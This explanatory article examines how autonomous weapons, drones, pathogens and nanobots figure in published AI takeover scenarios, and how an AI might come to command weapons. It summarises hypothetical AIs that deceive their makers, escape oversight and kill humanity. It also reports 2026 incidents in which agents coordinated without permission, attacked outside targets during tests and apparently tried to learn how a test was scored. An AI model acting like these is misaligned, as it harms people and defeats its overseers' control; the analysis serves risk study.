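# Autonomous weapons in AI takeover scenarios: missiles, drones, robots and nanobots

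## What is an AI takeover, and what would weapons have to do in one?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over the world's future against human wishes, and people can no longer take it back. The idea is older than the computer. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", the robots eventually revolt. Much later fiction also shows machines that see people as an enemy and fight them. Researchers who worry about takeover usually imagine instead an AI that pursues some goal of its own and pushes people aside, or kills them, because they are in the way.

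The last part of the definition matters most. If an AI shut down a power grid for a week and engineers then switched the AI off, that would be a disaster but not a takeover, because people would have regained control. An AI could also take over without killing anyone.

### Disempowerment and extinction

Disempowerment means that people permanently lose control, whether or not they die. AI systems might run the companies, the power grids and in effect the governments, while eight billion people lived under arrangements they could no longer change. Extinction is a much narrower outcome, but the literature often conflates the two. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides of the debate used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. The philosopher Toby Ord counts a permanent collapse of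 civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia, as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve the term for extinction because, they say, most of the debate is about that.

Taking control and killing everyone would require different things of weapons. An AI that needed only control could stop fighting once nobody was able to resist it, but an AI that set out to kill everyone would have to keep going, against people who posed no threat and lived far from anything worth attacking. Killing 99% of humanity would still leave about 80 million people alive. So a weapon might be enough to win a war and take control, yet be nowhere near able to end the species.

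### Why an AI might seek power

The main argument rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will achieve less if someone switches it off and more if it has extra hardware, energy and money. The intermediate goals usually listed, which Swoboda and colleagues trace to Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro among others, are self-preservation, acquiring resources, improving cognition and protecting the system's goals from change. The next step is that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a machine, so a capable AI may end up with a goal different from the one its makers intended. The stock example is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. When the makers notice and try to correct the AI, it has a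 reason to resist, because it will not achieve its present goal if it is switched off or given a different one. If by then it is far more capable than they are, perhaps because it has improved its own design, they may fail to stop it.

Every step of this argument has critics. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, in a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, called the claim that such systems could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2018 that the drive to dominate comes from natural selection and that an engineered system need not share it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun sees no reason to build drives like self-preservation into machines. Instrumental convergence does not quite depend on an inherited or built-in drive,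 because it derives self-preservation from its usefulness. But Pinker's and LeCun's doubts do bear on one of its premises, that future systems will pursue fixed goals consistently enough, and for long enough, for the reasoning to apply. Facts about missiles and drones cannot settle whether that premise is true, but they can help answer how much an AI could achieve with machines that kill if it did seek control.

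### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Its appearance doesn't matter, so a gun turret on a warship may qualify, while a humanoid robot that needs a soldier's approval for every shot would not. The Turkish outlet Anews explained in November 2026 that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. The weapon doesn't have to use AI, since a sensor and a fixed description of the target can be enough.

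Official wordings are similar. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers a weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). At the United Nations, states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. The *Rolling text* (2025) of its expert group described a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), judged a later draft of the characterization workable. The group's chair told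 a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

Just before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gave delegates his interpretation that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing," according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered but not adopted wordings based on a system's purpose or primary function. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives more weight to how armies choose to use a weapon. Its example is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator who supervises and can intervene, and in 2023 the company's chief executive described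 a stricter practice, in which the operator makes the final decision on each attack. The Altius would seem to count as autonomous under the chair's interpretation, although its users reportedly run it as a semi-autonomous weapon, according to Just Security.

Both views are useful to a military lawyer, but the capability test is the better guide for the takeover question, because a rule requiring a person to be in charge works only as long as whoever controls the weapon follows it.

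### In, on and out of the loop

People debating autonomous weapons often classify them by the human role in the "loop", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 worked this way. The Switchblade is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area, then dives on a target and destroys itself. According to Just Security, operators largely piloted it themselves and gave up control only at the final dive. Terminal guidance software then held it on its target. Such software steers a weapon over the last stretch, usually towards something a person has chosen.

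A human on the loop can stop an attack but does not have to approve it. One example is the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. Navies have used guns of this type since the 1970s. The crew sets the criteria, and the gun finds and fires at whatever meets them, because an approaching missile leaves no time for a person to approve each shot.

When humans are out of the loop, nobody is involved after the weapon is launched. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, detects enemy radars by their emissions and attacks them. Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's technical definition.

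These examples show that a weapon's autonomy has little to do with its age or sophistication. If a pilot watches a drone's video feed, picks the target and gives the command to attack, the drone is not autonomous, however new it is. A ship's gun designed in the 1970s may be autonomous, depending on the mode in which the crew runs it and on whose definition applies. The American definition includes weapons that an operator supervises. France has used a much narrower definition, a system that can change its own rules of operation, and an old air-defence gun would hardly qualify. Mines also attack without anyone's approval, but the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the earlier version of the American directive, excluded them, along with munitions that an operator guides by hand.

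The loop terms are shorthand, not law. "Human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 update. Michael Horowitz (2025), who was responsible for the policy at the Pentagon during that update, complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and world leaders still often cite an American requirement that does not exist.

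### Swarms, and the problem of groups

A drone swarm is a set of drones that coordinate with one another, for instance by sharing what they detect or dividing up the targets, so an attack with many drones does not always involve a swarm. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with quadcopters whose operators selected the final targets on their screens. Each drone also had software that could adjust its flight if it lost the signal. This was a mass attack by drones with some autonomy, but nothing in Just Security's description of it implies that they worked together. Coordination is also separate from autonomy. A swarm could wait for one person to approve every strike, while a single Harpy can attack without approval or help from other drones.

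The boundary is harder to draw when the target is a group. In an example from the same article, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful that a person has still chosen the targets. In den Bosch said that a weapon is autonomous only when it is given a class of targets and decides which of them to engage, not when the attackers have themselves identified the formation. By that distinction, the swarm would seem to become autonomous once its software has to work out which tanks to attack, though he did not discuss this case.

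An autonomous weapon such as the Harpy, which only attacks radars, has no aim of taking power. An AI that took over by force would have to command weapons, which it could do from a data centre thousands of kilometres away. Those weapons would not strictly need to be autonomous, since an AI could in principle replace the remote pilot. In a related point about ordinary military planning, Just Security says that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of linked platforms than in any one weapon, in which case definitions written for single weapons would fit badly. Much military AI today only analyses information and recommends actions to people, so it is not an autonomous weapon under any of the definitions above.

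### The carrier and what it carries

Missiles, drones and ground robots do harm by delivering a payload, such as a bullet, an explosive charge or a nuclear warhead. The carrier determines the weapon's range, speed and cost, and whether it can find one person in a forest, while the payload determines how many people die. A missile with a conventional warhead can wreck a building, and a similar missile with a nuclear warhead can wreck a city.

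So a claim that drones could kill everyone needs to specify what the drones would carry. If they would carry weapons of mass destruction, most of the killing power comes from those weapons, and drones are one of several ways to deliver them. In scenarios with nanobots, by contrast, the machine that reaches the victim may also be the weapon.

### Four tasks for a lethal takeover

Published scenarios differ over weapons, speed and motive, but together they require force for four tasks. This list is a summary, and no single author sets it out in this form.

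1. Defeat armed forces. States have armies, air forces and in some cases nuclear weapons, and they would use them against an AI that they recognised as an enemy. The AI would have to destroy these forces, paralyse them or win control of them.
2. Protect the AI's own hardware. An AI runs on chips, and the chips need buildings, electricity, cooling and network links. People who were losing everywhere else could still win by cutting the power.
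3. Reach dispersed people. Those who survived the fighting would be spread over farms, islands, mountains and ships. Most of them would be of no military interest, which also means that no military system keeps track of them.
4. Leave an industry that runs without humans. Power stations break down and chips wear out. If everyone who mines, refines, repairs and transports is dead, machines have to do all of it, including making more machines.

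An AI would need to protect its hardware and keep an industry running if it sought to preserve itself, as the instrumental convergence argument predicts. An AI whose goal did not depend on its own survival could skip both tasks, which would make its job easier. An AI that sought only to disempower people would not need to hunt down scattered survivors, and it could put off building its own industry for as long as living people kept the old one running. An AI that meant to kill everyone and outlast them would have to do every task on the list. The tasks also conflict, because a weapon destructive enough to kill people over a wide area is likely to ruin the power lines and factories there too.

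A weapon can suit one task in a takeover and not others. The Harpy is good at one part of defeating armed forces, since air defences rely on radar and a working radar gives away its position. It cannot guard a data centre against a team of soldiers with explosives, or find a family in a village, since the family emits no radar signal. For legal reasons, the ICRC similarly distinguishes weapons that target radars, tanks and warships, which are military by nature, from weapons that target people. A Harpy also destroys itself along with its target, so a long campaign would use up the stock and then depend on the factory that makes more and the people who work there.

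## What weapons do the published takeover scenarios use?

Missiles, drones and armed robots appear in many published takeover scenarios, but they seldom cause most of the deaths. Most people who have written out a takeover step by step noticed that weapons run out and factories need workers, which largely explains the weapons they chose. Some assume an AI clever enough to invent a weapon that builds itself. Others have the AI wait for years while people build robots for it.

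### Weapons an AI would have to invent

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom begins with what an AI might be able to do and discusses weapons only later. He lists six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, an AI has one of these powers only if it substantially outdoes the rest of civilisation combined. The takeover has four phases. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. Second, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement and gains any superpowers it lacked. Third, it prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping human control if it needs to. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps by killing people at the outset so that nobody can oppose it.

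Bostrom spends little time on how a superintelligent AI would kill people. In one of his examples, hidden nanofactories all over the globe release mosquito-like robots that seek out their targets, and he adds that such an AI could probably think of something more effective. That is reasonable given his premise, but the scenario depends almost entirely on that premise. An AI that can out-research the whole of civilisation can presumably out-research its armies too. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the inference from intelligence to power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans spectacular power over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase before it had no such effect, and suggested that a supercomputer might stand to a person as an elephant stands to a mouse.

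Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the best-known nanobot scenario in his 2022 post *AGI Ruin*. His AI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air. They spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at once. Nobody has built anything like them. The essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* points out that Yudkowsky offered this as a "lower bound" scenario, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well. Ruling out nanobots would therefore not rule out a superintelligence killing everyone by other means.

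In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin, who writes about extinction risks, explained why nanobots are convenient for a takeover story. The AI could build them unseen within weeks and kill everyone before anyone struck back, and it would need no human labour afterwards. It could also move its computation onto the new machinery, with its own energy supply, leaving people no data centres to bomb. A single invention would therefore accomplish all four tasks of a lethal takeover. But many readers think superintelligence and nanotechnology are each unlikely, and the combination even less likely, which Turchin thinks accounts for much of the scepticism about AI risk.

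### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to make the case without either. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, assumes an AI that can do roughly what a remote worker can.

He bases his argument on how many copies of the AI could run, using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. If training the first such AI takes 10^30 calculations, and running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second, then the computing power used in training could run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run about 300 million copies for a year each, which is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

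The AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario have no bodies, and people could shut down their servers. So they first need an "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers and factories safely. They might get human allies to rent it, or deceive a company into believing that its servers are busy with ordinary work. If AIs already operate military drones by then, they could use the drones to defend some territory. They might also make a deal with a government. At first, the headquarters would only have to be dangerous enough that people hesitated to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

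Karnofsky leaves open how the AIs would carry out the final assault. They might build overwhelming amounts of military equipment, seize or disable everyone else's through computer networks, or use something extremely powerful such as a biological weapon. This leaves a gap, because 300 million skilled AI copies would need steel, chips and time to become a fighting force. He also assumes that AIs all over the world coordinate against people "for some weird reason", and postpones explaining why. If a good share of them stayed on the human side, the total number of copies would no longer matter much.

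### Robots first, killing later

The pseudonymous writer Roko thinks an AI takeover would look less like the *Terminator* films, where the AI Skynet sends robots to fight people, and more like Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment while the operators saw normal readings. In Roko's *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), a vastly superhuman AI advises an AI company and secretly copies itself into rival companies' systems. Some companies get scared and try to shut the AI down, but they only fall behind their competitors. The AI then persuades people to install helpful robots and drones throughout their economies and armed forces, and perhaps engineers a war so that no country dares to automate more slowly than its enemies. All this might take 20 years.

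In Roko's scenario, once machines do all the work, the AI can turn military drones on people, release a virus, use household robots, or give one side in a war a booby-trapped weapon that kills everybody. Roko does not choose between these methods because he thinks the killing is easier than the "hard part", which is automating the economy so that it keeps running after the workers are dead.

Turchin reaches a similar view from much weaker assumptions. He imagines a world where nanotechnology does not work and no AI can become enormously more intelligent than people, and describes three steps the AI would take.

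1. It takes over one country, through manipulation and with human help, and rules it through human puppets. Turchin doubts that any military would simply put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons, since nuclear forces are cautious and afraid of being hacked. An AI that already ran the country would get the weapons anyway.
2. It builds a robotic infrastructure there, with robots building more robots. Some would be humanoid, so that they could operate machinery designed for people. Chip factories would be the main difficulty.
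3. It attacks everyone else with biological weapons that drones deliver, with nuclear strikes on anything that could retaliate, and with drone swarms against whoever is left.

The second step is the hardest to believe. Turchin says that it would take around a year, that much of it should be underground, and that it would have to become comparable in size to the world economy. He concedes that it could be difficult to hide and that the country would be most vulnerable to attack during this time.

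These doubts do not affect Turchin's main conclusion, because it does not depend on his timetable. Any AI that kills all humans and also takes over the planet needs an infrastructure that runs without people, whatever it kills them with. This claim is narrower than the title of his post, since Turchin also says that an AI without robots could kill everyone and perish with them, or rule over living people and have them do the work.

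### A pathogen first, drones afterwards

The scenarios of 2025 are much more detailed, and in several of them disease causes most of the deaths. One of these is *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer. His AI, U3, works about 1,000 times as fast as human experts and secretly develops biological weapons in laboratories whose staff think they work for a start-up. But diseases would not reach nuclear submarines or pilots in sealed shelters, and the surviving forces might destroy U3's first factories. So U3 uses false intelligence and a forged order to start a war between the United States and China. It had hoped for a nuclear war, but the two countries instead fire most of their conventional long-range missiles at each other within two weeks.

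U3 releases the pathogens only after this. The remnants of the old militaries attack its hidden bases, and U3 defends them with decoys, drones, missiles and armed robots until its opponents run out of equipment, which they can no longer repair. After about half a year, 3% of humanity is alive, which would be roughly 240 million people. Some of them are members of criminal groups and cults whom U3 has recruited and protected from the disease, and they build its production lines under constant surveillance. Robots do not outnumber human labourers until 2031, four years later. Because U3 keeps some humans as workers, Clymer's scenario does not need industry that can run without people from the start.

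*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) has two endings. In the "race" ending, people give the AI nearly everything it needs to take over. An American AI persuades military leaders that China is building terrifying weapons, and they agree to take humans out of the loop. Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing. Both countries open special zones where AIs direct the construction of factories that produce huge numbers of robots. By 2029 the weapons include insect-sized drones that poison soldiers, bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones, and new nuclear missiles and interceptors.

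The two countries never use this arsenal against each other. Their AIs negotiate a peace and arrange for a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AIs' own goals. By then the arms race has given the AIs factories, robots and political trust, and the robots keep multiplying. In 2030 Consensus-1 decides that people are in its way and releases biological weapons that infect almost everyone before anyone falls ill. Drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. The scenario does not explain how drones reach the submarines, though the robot economy fills large parts of the ocean by then.

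In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, disputed the biological step. He called it "far from the slam-dunk that the scenario describes" and asked what would happen if both sides had powerful AI. His objection also matters for the drones, because if the disease spared one person in ten, they would have to find 800 million survivors, and this would become the main part of the campaign.

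Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Sable, the AI in its central story, also releases a disease, but it still needs human workers at that stage. The disease weakens humanity and makes people depend on AI for treatment, while robots gradually take over the work.

### When drones do most of the killing

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a scenario in which states fight a war with drones. The paper classifies the ways all or almost all humans might die by who, if anyone, intended to kill, and in this scenario states did. Robots do more and more of the mining, farming and manufacturing, so countries trade less and have less to lose from war. Governments replace soldiers with drones, and then replace the drones' operators with AI, because only software can command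 tens of millions of drones at once. To look tough, leaders program red lines into the fleets. When one side crosses a line, the other side's drones retaliate too strongly, which crosses another line. Leaders who try to stop the escalation look weak to their voters, and the drones keep fighting while people die out.

This scenario is hardly a takeover, since no AI is trying to gain control. Critch and Tsimerman say only that the escalation ends in a global war that kills almost all humans. They don't explain why drones that states built to defend borders and fight other fleets would seek out villagers on a remote island.

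In another of their futures an AI does intend to kill. It starts with drones and humanoid robots that a robotics company has supplied at a discount for an entertainment show, and uses a robot to deliver a bribe for a copy of a more capable AI's code. The two AIs announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A sizeable minority of people accept them as a government, and the AIs' side wins a war against the rest in which a large part of humanity dies. The AIs then quietly build a robot economy, and when it no longer needs human workers they use the remaining people and the rest of the living world as raw material.

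### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Ability of the AI | How it gets force | What kills most people | What drones and robots do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Outdoes all of civilisation in key fields | Invents weapons in secret | Left open | Tiny robots hunt people, in one example |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Superintelligent | Designs nanobots that copy themselves | Nanobots | Nothing beyond the nanobots |
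| Karnofsky, 2022 | Human level, hundreds of millions of copies | Allies, money, deception, weapons it already operates | Left open | Defend a headquarters, perhaps fight |
| *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, 2023 | Vastly superhuman | People install its robots everywhere | Left open | Run the economy, perhaps kill |
| Turchin, about 2023 | No extreme superintelligence | Takes over one country | Biological and nuclear weapons | Build the economy, deliver weapons, hunt survivors |
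| Clymer, 2025 | About 1,000 times expert speed | Secret laboratories and bases, human recruits | Pathogens | Defend bases, wear down armies |
| *AI 2027*, race ending, 2025 | Far beyond any human | Governments give it military roles and factories | Pathogens | Build the economy, kill survivors |
| Critch and Tsimerman, drone war, 2025 | Commands huge fleets, no aim of its own | States build the fleets | War between automated fleets | Do the fighting |
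| Critch and Tsimerman, AI intent, 2025 | Superhuman in all important work | Human supporters, robots already in use | A war among people, then the AIs | Replace human labour |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Superhuman, and improving | Human helpers | Disease at first | Replace human labour |

Familiar weapons are central only in the drone war scenario, which doesn't really involve a plan. In Turchin's plot and *AI 2027*, drones find the people whom an earlier attack missed. In Karnofsky's and Clymer's scenarios, the AI uses weapons mainly to hold territory, so that people cannot destroy its computers and factories before it is strong enough. Robots in the table most often do ordinary work.

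Pathogens suit these scenarios better than explosives do, because a disease spreads by itself to places where no army would bother to go and leaves the AI's hardware and industry intact. That may be why several authors picked them. But the authors read and talk to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had chosen independently. Clymer, for example, thanks Kokotajlo and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for conversations that inspired his story.

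### What a scenario can and cannot show

Critch and Tsimerman wrote their scenarios to answer people who hear that AI might cause human extinction and ask "But how?". One coherent scenario is enough to refute the claim that there is no conceivable way for software to kill people on a large scale. Governments use scenarios for a similar purpose. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) invented several emergencies to check whether American agencies would notice them and could respond. They stressed that they were aiming for plausibility, not certainty.

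Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely. If a plot has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole plot has about a 33% chance of succeeding (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). But a takeover needs only one of many possible plots to succeed, so finding a step in *AI 2027* that would fail does not show that people are safe. Calculating the overall chance of a takeover would require probabilities for all the plots, and nobody has a good way to estimate them.

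The most detailed scenarios come with caveats. Clymer says that his is "not a prediction" and that his guesses are probably far off. Kokotajlo and his colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but still compare their task to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario correctly anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. That is a reason to take him seriously on the AI industry, but it is little evidence that he is right about drones or diseases.

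The chess comparison also makes the scenarios too hard to criticize. If the answer to every objection is that a superintelligence would find another way, then the particular weapons no longer matter, and the argument rests entirely on the AI's capabilities and goals. Much of the discussion in 2026 is about those capabilities and goals. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) mentions dangerous capabilities such as deception, programming and long-term planning, none of which is a weapon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that an AI might break into critical systems or steal sensitive information to gain bargaining leverage, which would be a way to gain power through threats.

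Evidence about motives is also thin. Existing AI systems sometimes behave in unintended ways, and one early chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and ruin him. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. In 2023 the researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that AI systems with the wrong goals would seek power. She concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

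## How could an AI come to command weapons?

An AI in a data centre has no missiles or drones, so to take over by force it would first need to gain control of weapons. Armed forces could put it in command of theirs, it could hack into existing weapons systems, people could build weapons for it, or it could act through people who already command weapons. A scenario can combine these routes, as *AI 2027* and Clymer's story both do.

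### Armed forces hand over command

Delegation could lead to a takeover only if a government gave an AI real authority over weapons without noticing that the AI had aims of its own, and then found that authority hard to take back. If officers can switch the AI off and fly the same drones by hand, they still control the weapons.

Armed forces already use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, though mostly for work that staff officers and clerks used to do. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of the company's model, Claude. The American military also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report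 relayed in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to an internal AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

Much of this work is mundane. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) that cut the time a cyber job took at an Army division from 100 hours to 15. Recruiters use another Army tool to find out which waiver an applicant needs.

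Other projects are closer to combat. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. In one, the Marine Corps is testing a network of AI agents that would help battalions and smaller units make decisions in heavy fighting when they have lost contact with their commanders, according to *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, an article about the review in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. This is far short of commanding an army, but nobody higher up could check the advice, and the officers receiving it would have little time to do so.

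The GAO also asked officials on the 10 projects about the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines, which come from a memo, are not binding. Still, the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

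The usual argument that armies will go further is about speed. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that competition could push armies to take people out of the loop even if they did not want to. If one side's machines make worse decisions but make them much faster, the other side may have to match their speed. Scharre compares this to the stock market, where algorithms trade in milliseconds and sometimes cause a "flash crash". Nobody could stop a "flash war" between such machines the way exchanges can halt trading during a crash.

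Scharre thinks that fighting too fast for people may be several decades away, and he gives reasons why armies might resist it. Senior American officers strongly believe in keeping humans in control, partly because they know that AI gets things wrong. An officer can also act sensibly on an ambiguous order, such as one to use force in self-defence but not start a war, and Scharre is unsure that an AI would grasp the consequences the same way. During the 2026 conflict with Iran, the American military confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools but said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

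It is reasonable to think that armed forces would never knowingly hand over decisive command, and that nuclear forces would be the least likely to, and the evidence from 2026 mostly supports this. But a military could lose much of its control without deciding to give it up, because an AI with no formal authority could still have a great deal of influence. Suppose that an AI reads the intelligence, finds the targets and drafts the plan. The officer who approves the plan makes the final decision, but knows only what the AI has shown. An officer could look into each of ten proposed strikes a day, but with a thousand a day, approval would become a formality.

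### What the AI companies allow

The companies that make frontier models set some limits on military use, and in 2026 one of those limits led to a court fight. Anthropic accepted most military work but refused to let the Department of Defense use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected that today's models are too unreliable to power them and that, without proper oversight, the weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. The dispute was largely about who decides how the military may use Claude, since NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose.

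On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that allows the government to keep a company out of defence contracts. He did so under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. In August it won in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which called the record behind the government's actions "slim" and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

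On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the majority thought it reasonable to fear the model might stop cooperating during an operation. The dissenting judge would have required evidence of malicious intent. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude once it was in use, but the majority also relied on the company's continuing influence over the model, and considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

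The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it, and the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. A spokesperson said the department has stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained to CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also forbid battlefield management and weapons development. His account is hard to reconcile with Amodei's, which lists only two exceptions.

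OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's order. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI calls the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" a red line, and it repeated this in principles published in July, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the contract permits all lawful purposes and bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Pentagon policy has never required a human in the loop, the clause may forbid much less than the red line suggests. OpenAI says that the contract also ties use of its models to the rules as they stood when it was signed. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*,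 compared the published wording with American contract law and concluded that the contract apparently does not do this.

As a further safeguard, OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, behind its own safety software, and does not install it on devices such as drones. This makes it hard to put the model inside a weapon that has to keep working when its radio link fails. It is less of an obstacle to an AI that gives orders from a distance, as human commanders do. OpenAI's software and staff might notice such use, though they would also have to see through any attempt by the AI to conceal its aims. A limit that only one company insists on may not slow an army down much, since the Pentagon had other models to use when it dropped Claude.

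### Breaking into existing weapons

An AI that nobody had put in charge of weapons might try to take control of them through computer networks. It would need a path to a weapon's controls, and it would have to keep its access long enough to use the weapon before the owners disconnected it. The weapon would also have to work without a cooperative crew. Few weapons do, because people have to fuel, load and repair them.

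The best evidence for this route is a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted on real computer systems outside their authorised scope. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the most serious one and published its findings in August 2026. In July, during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In METR's judgment, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

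The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report. Anthropic also disclosed, at the end of July, that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

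These incidents show that agents can cooperate in large numbers without permission and cause harm outside the company running them, and that the company may take a week to realise it. An AI that set out to seize weapons would need those abilities and others. None of the incidents involved a weapon, and they do not show that an AI can get into a military network, let alone fire anything. Nor do they show an AI trying to gain power. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the three organisations happened during hacking tests, so the agents were doing roughly what the tests called for, but to the wrong targets.

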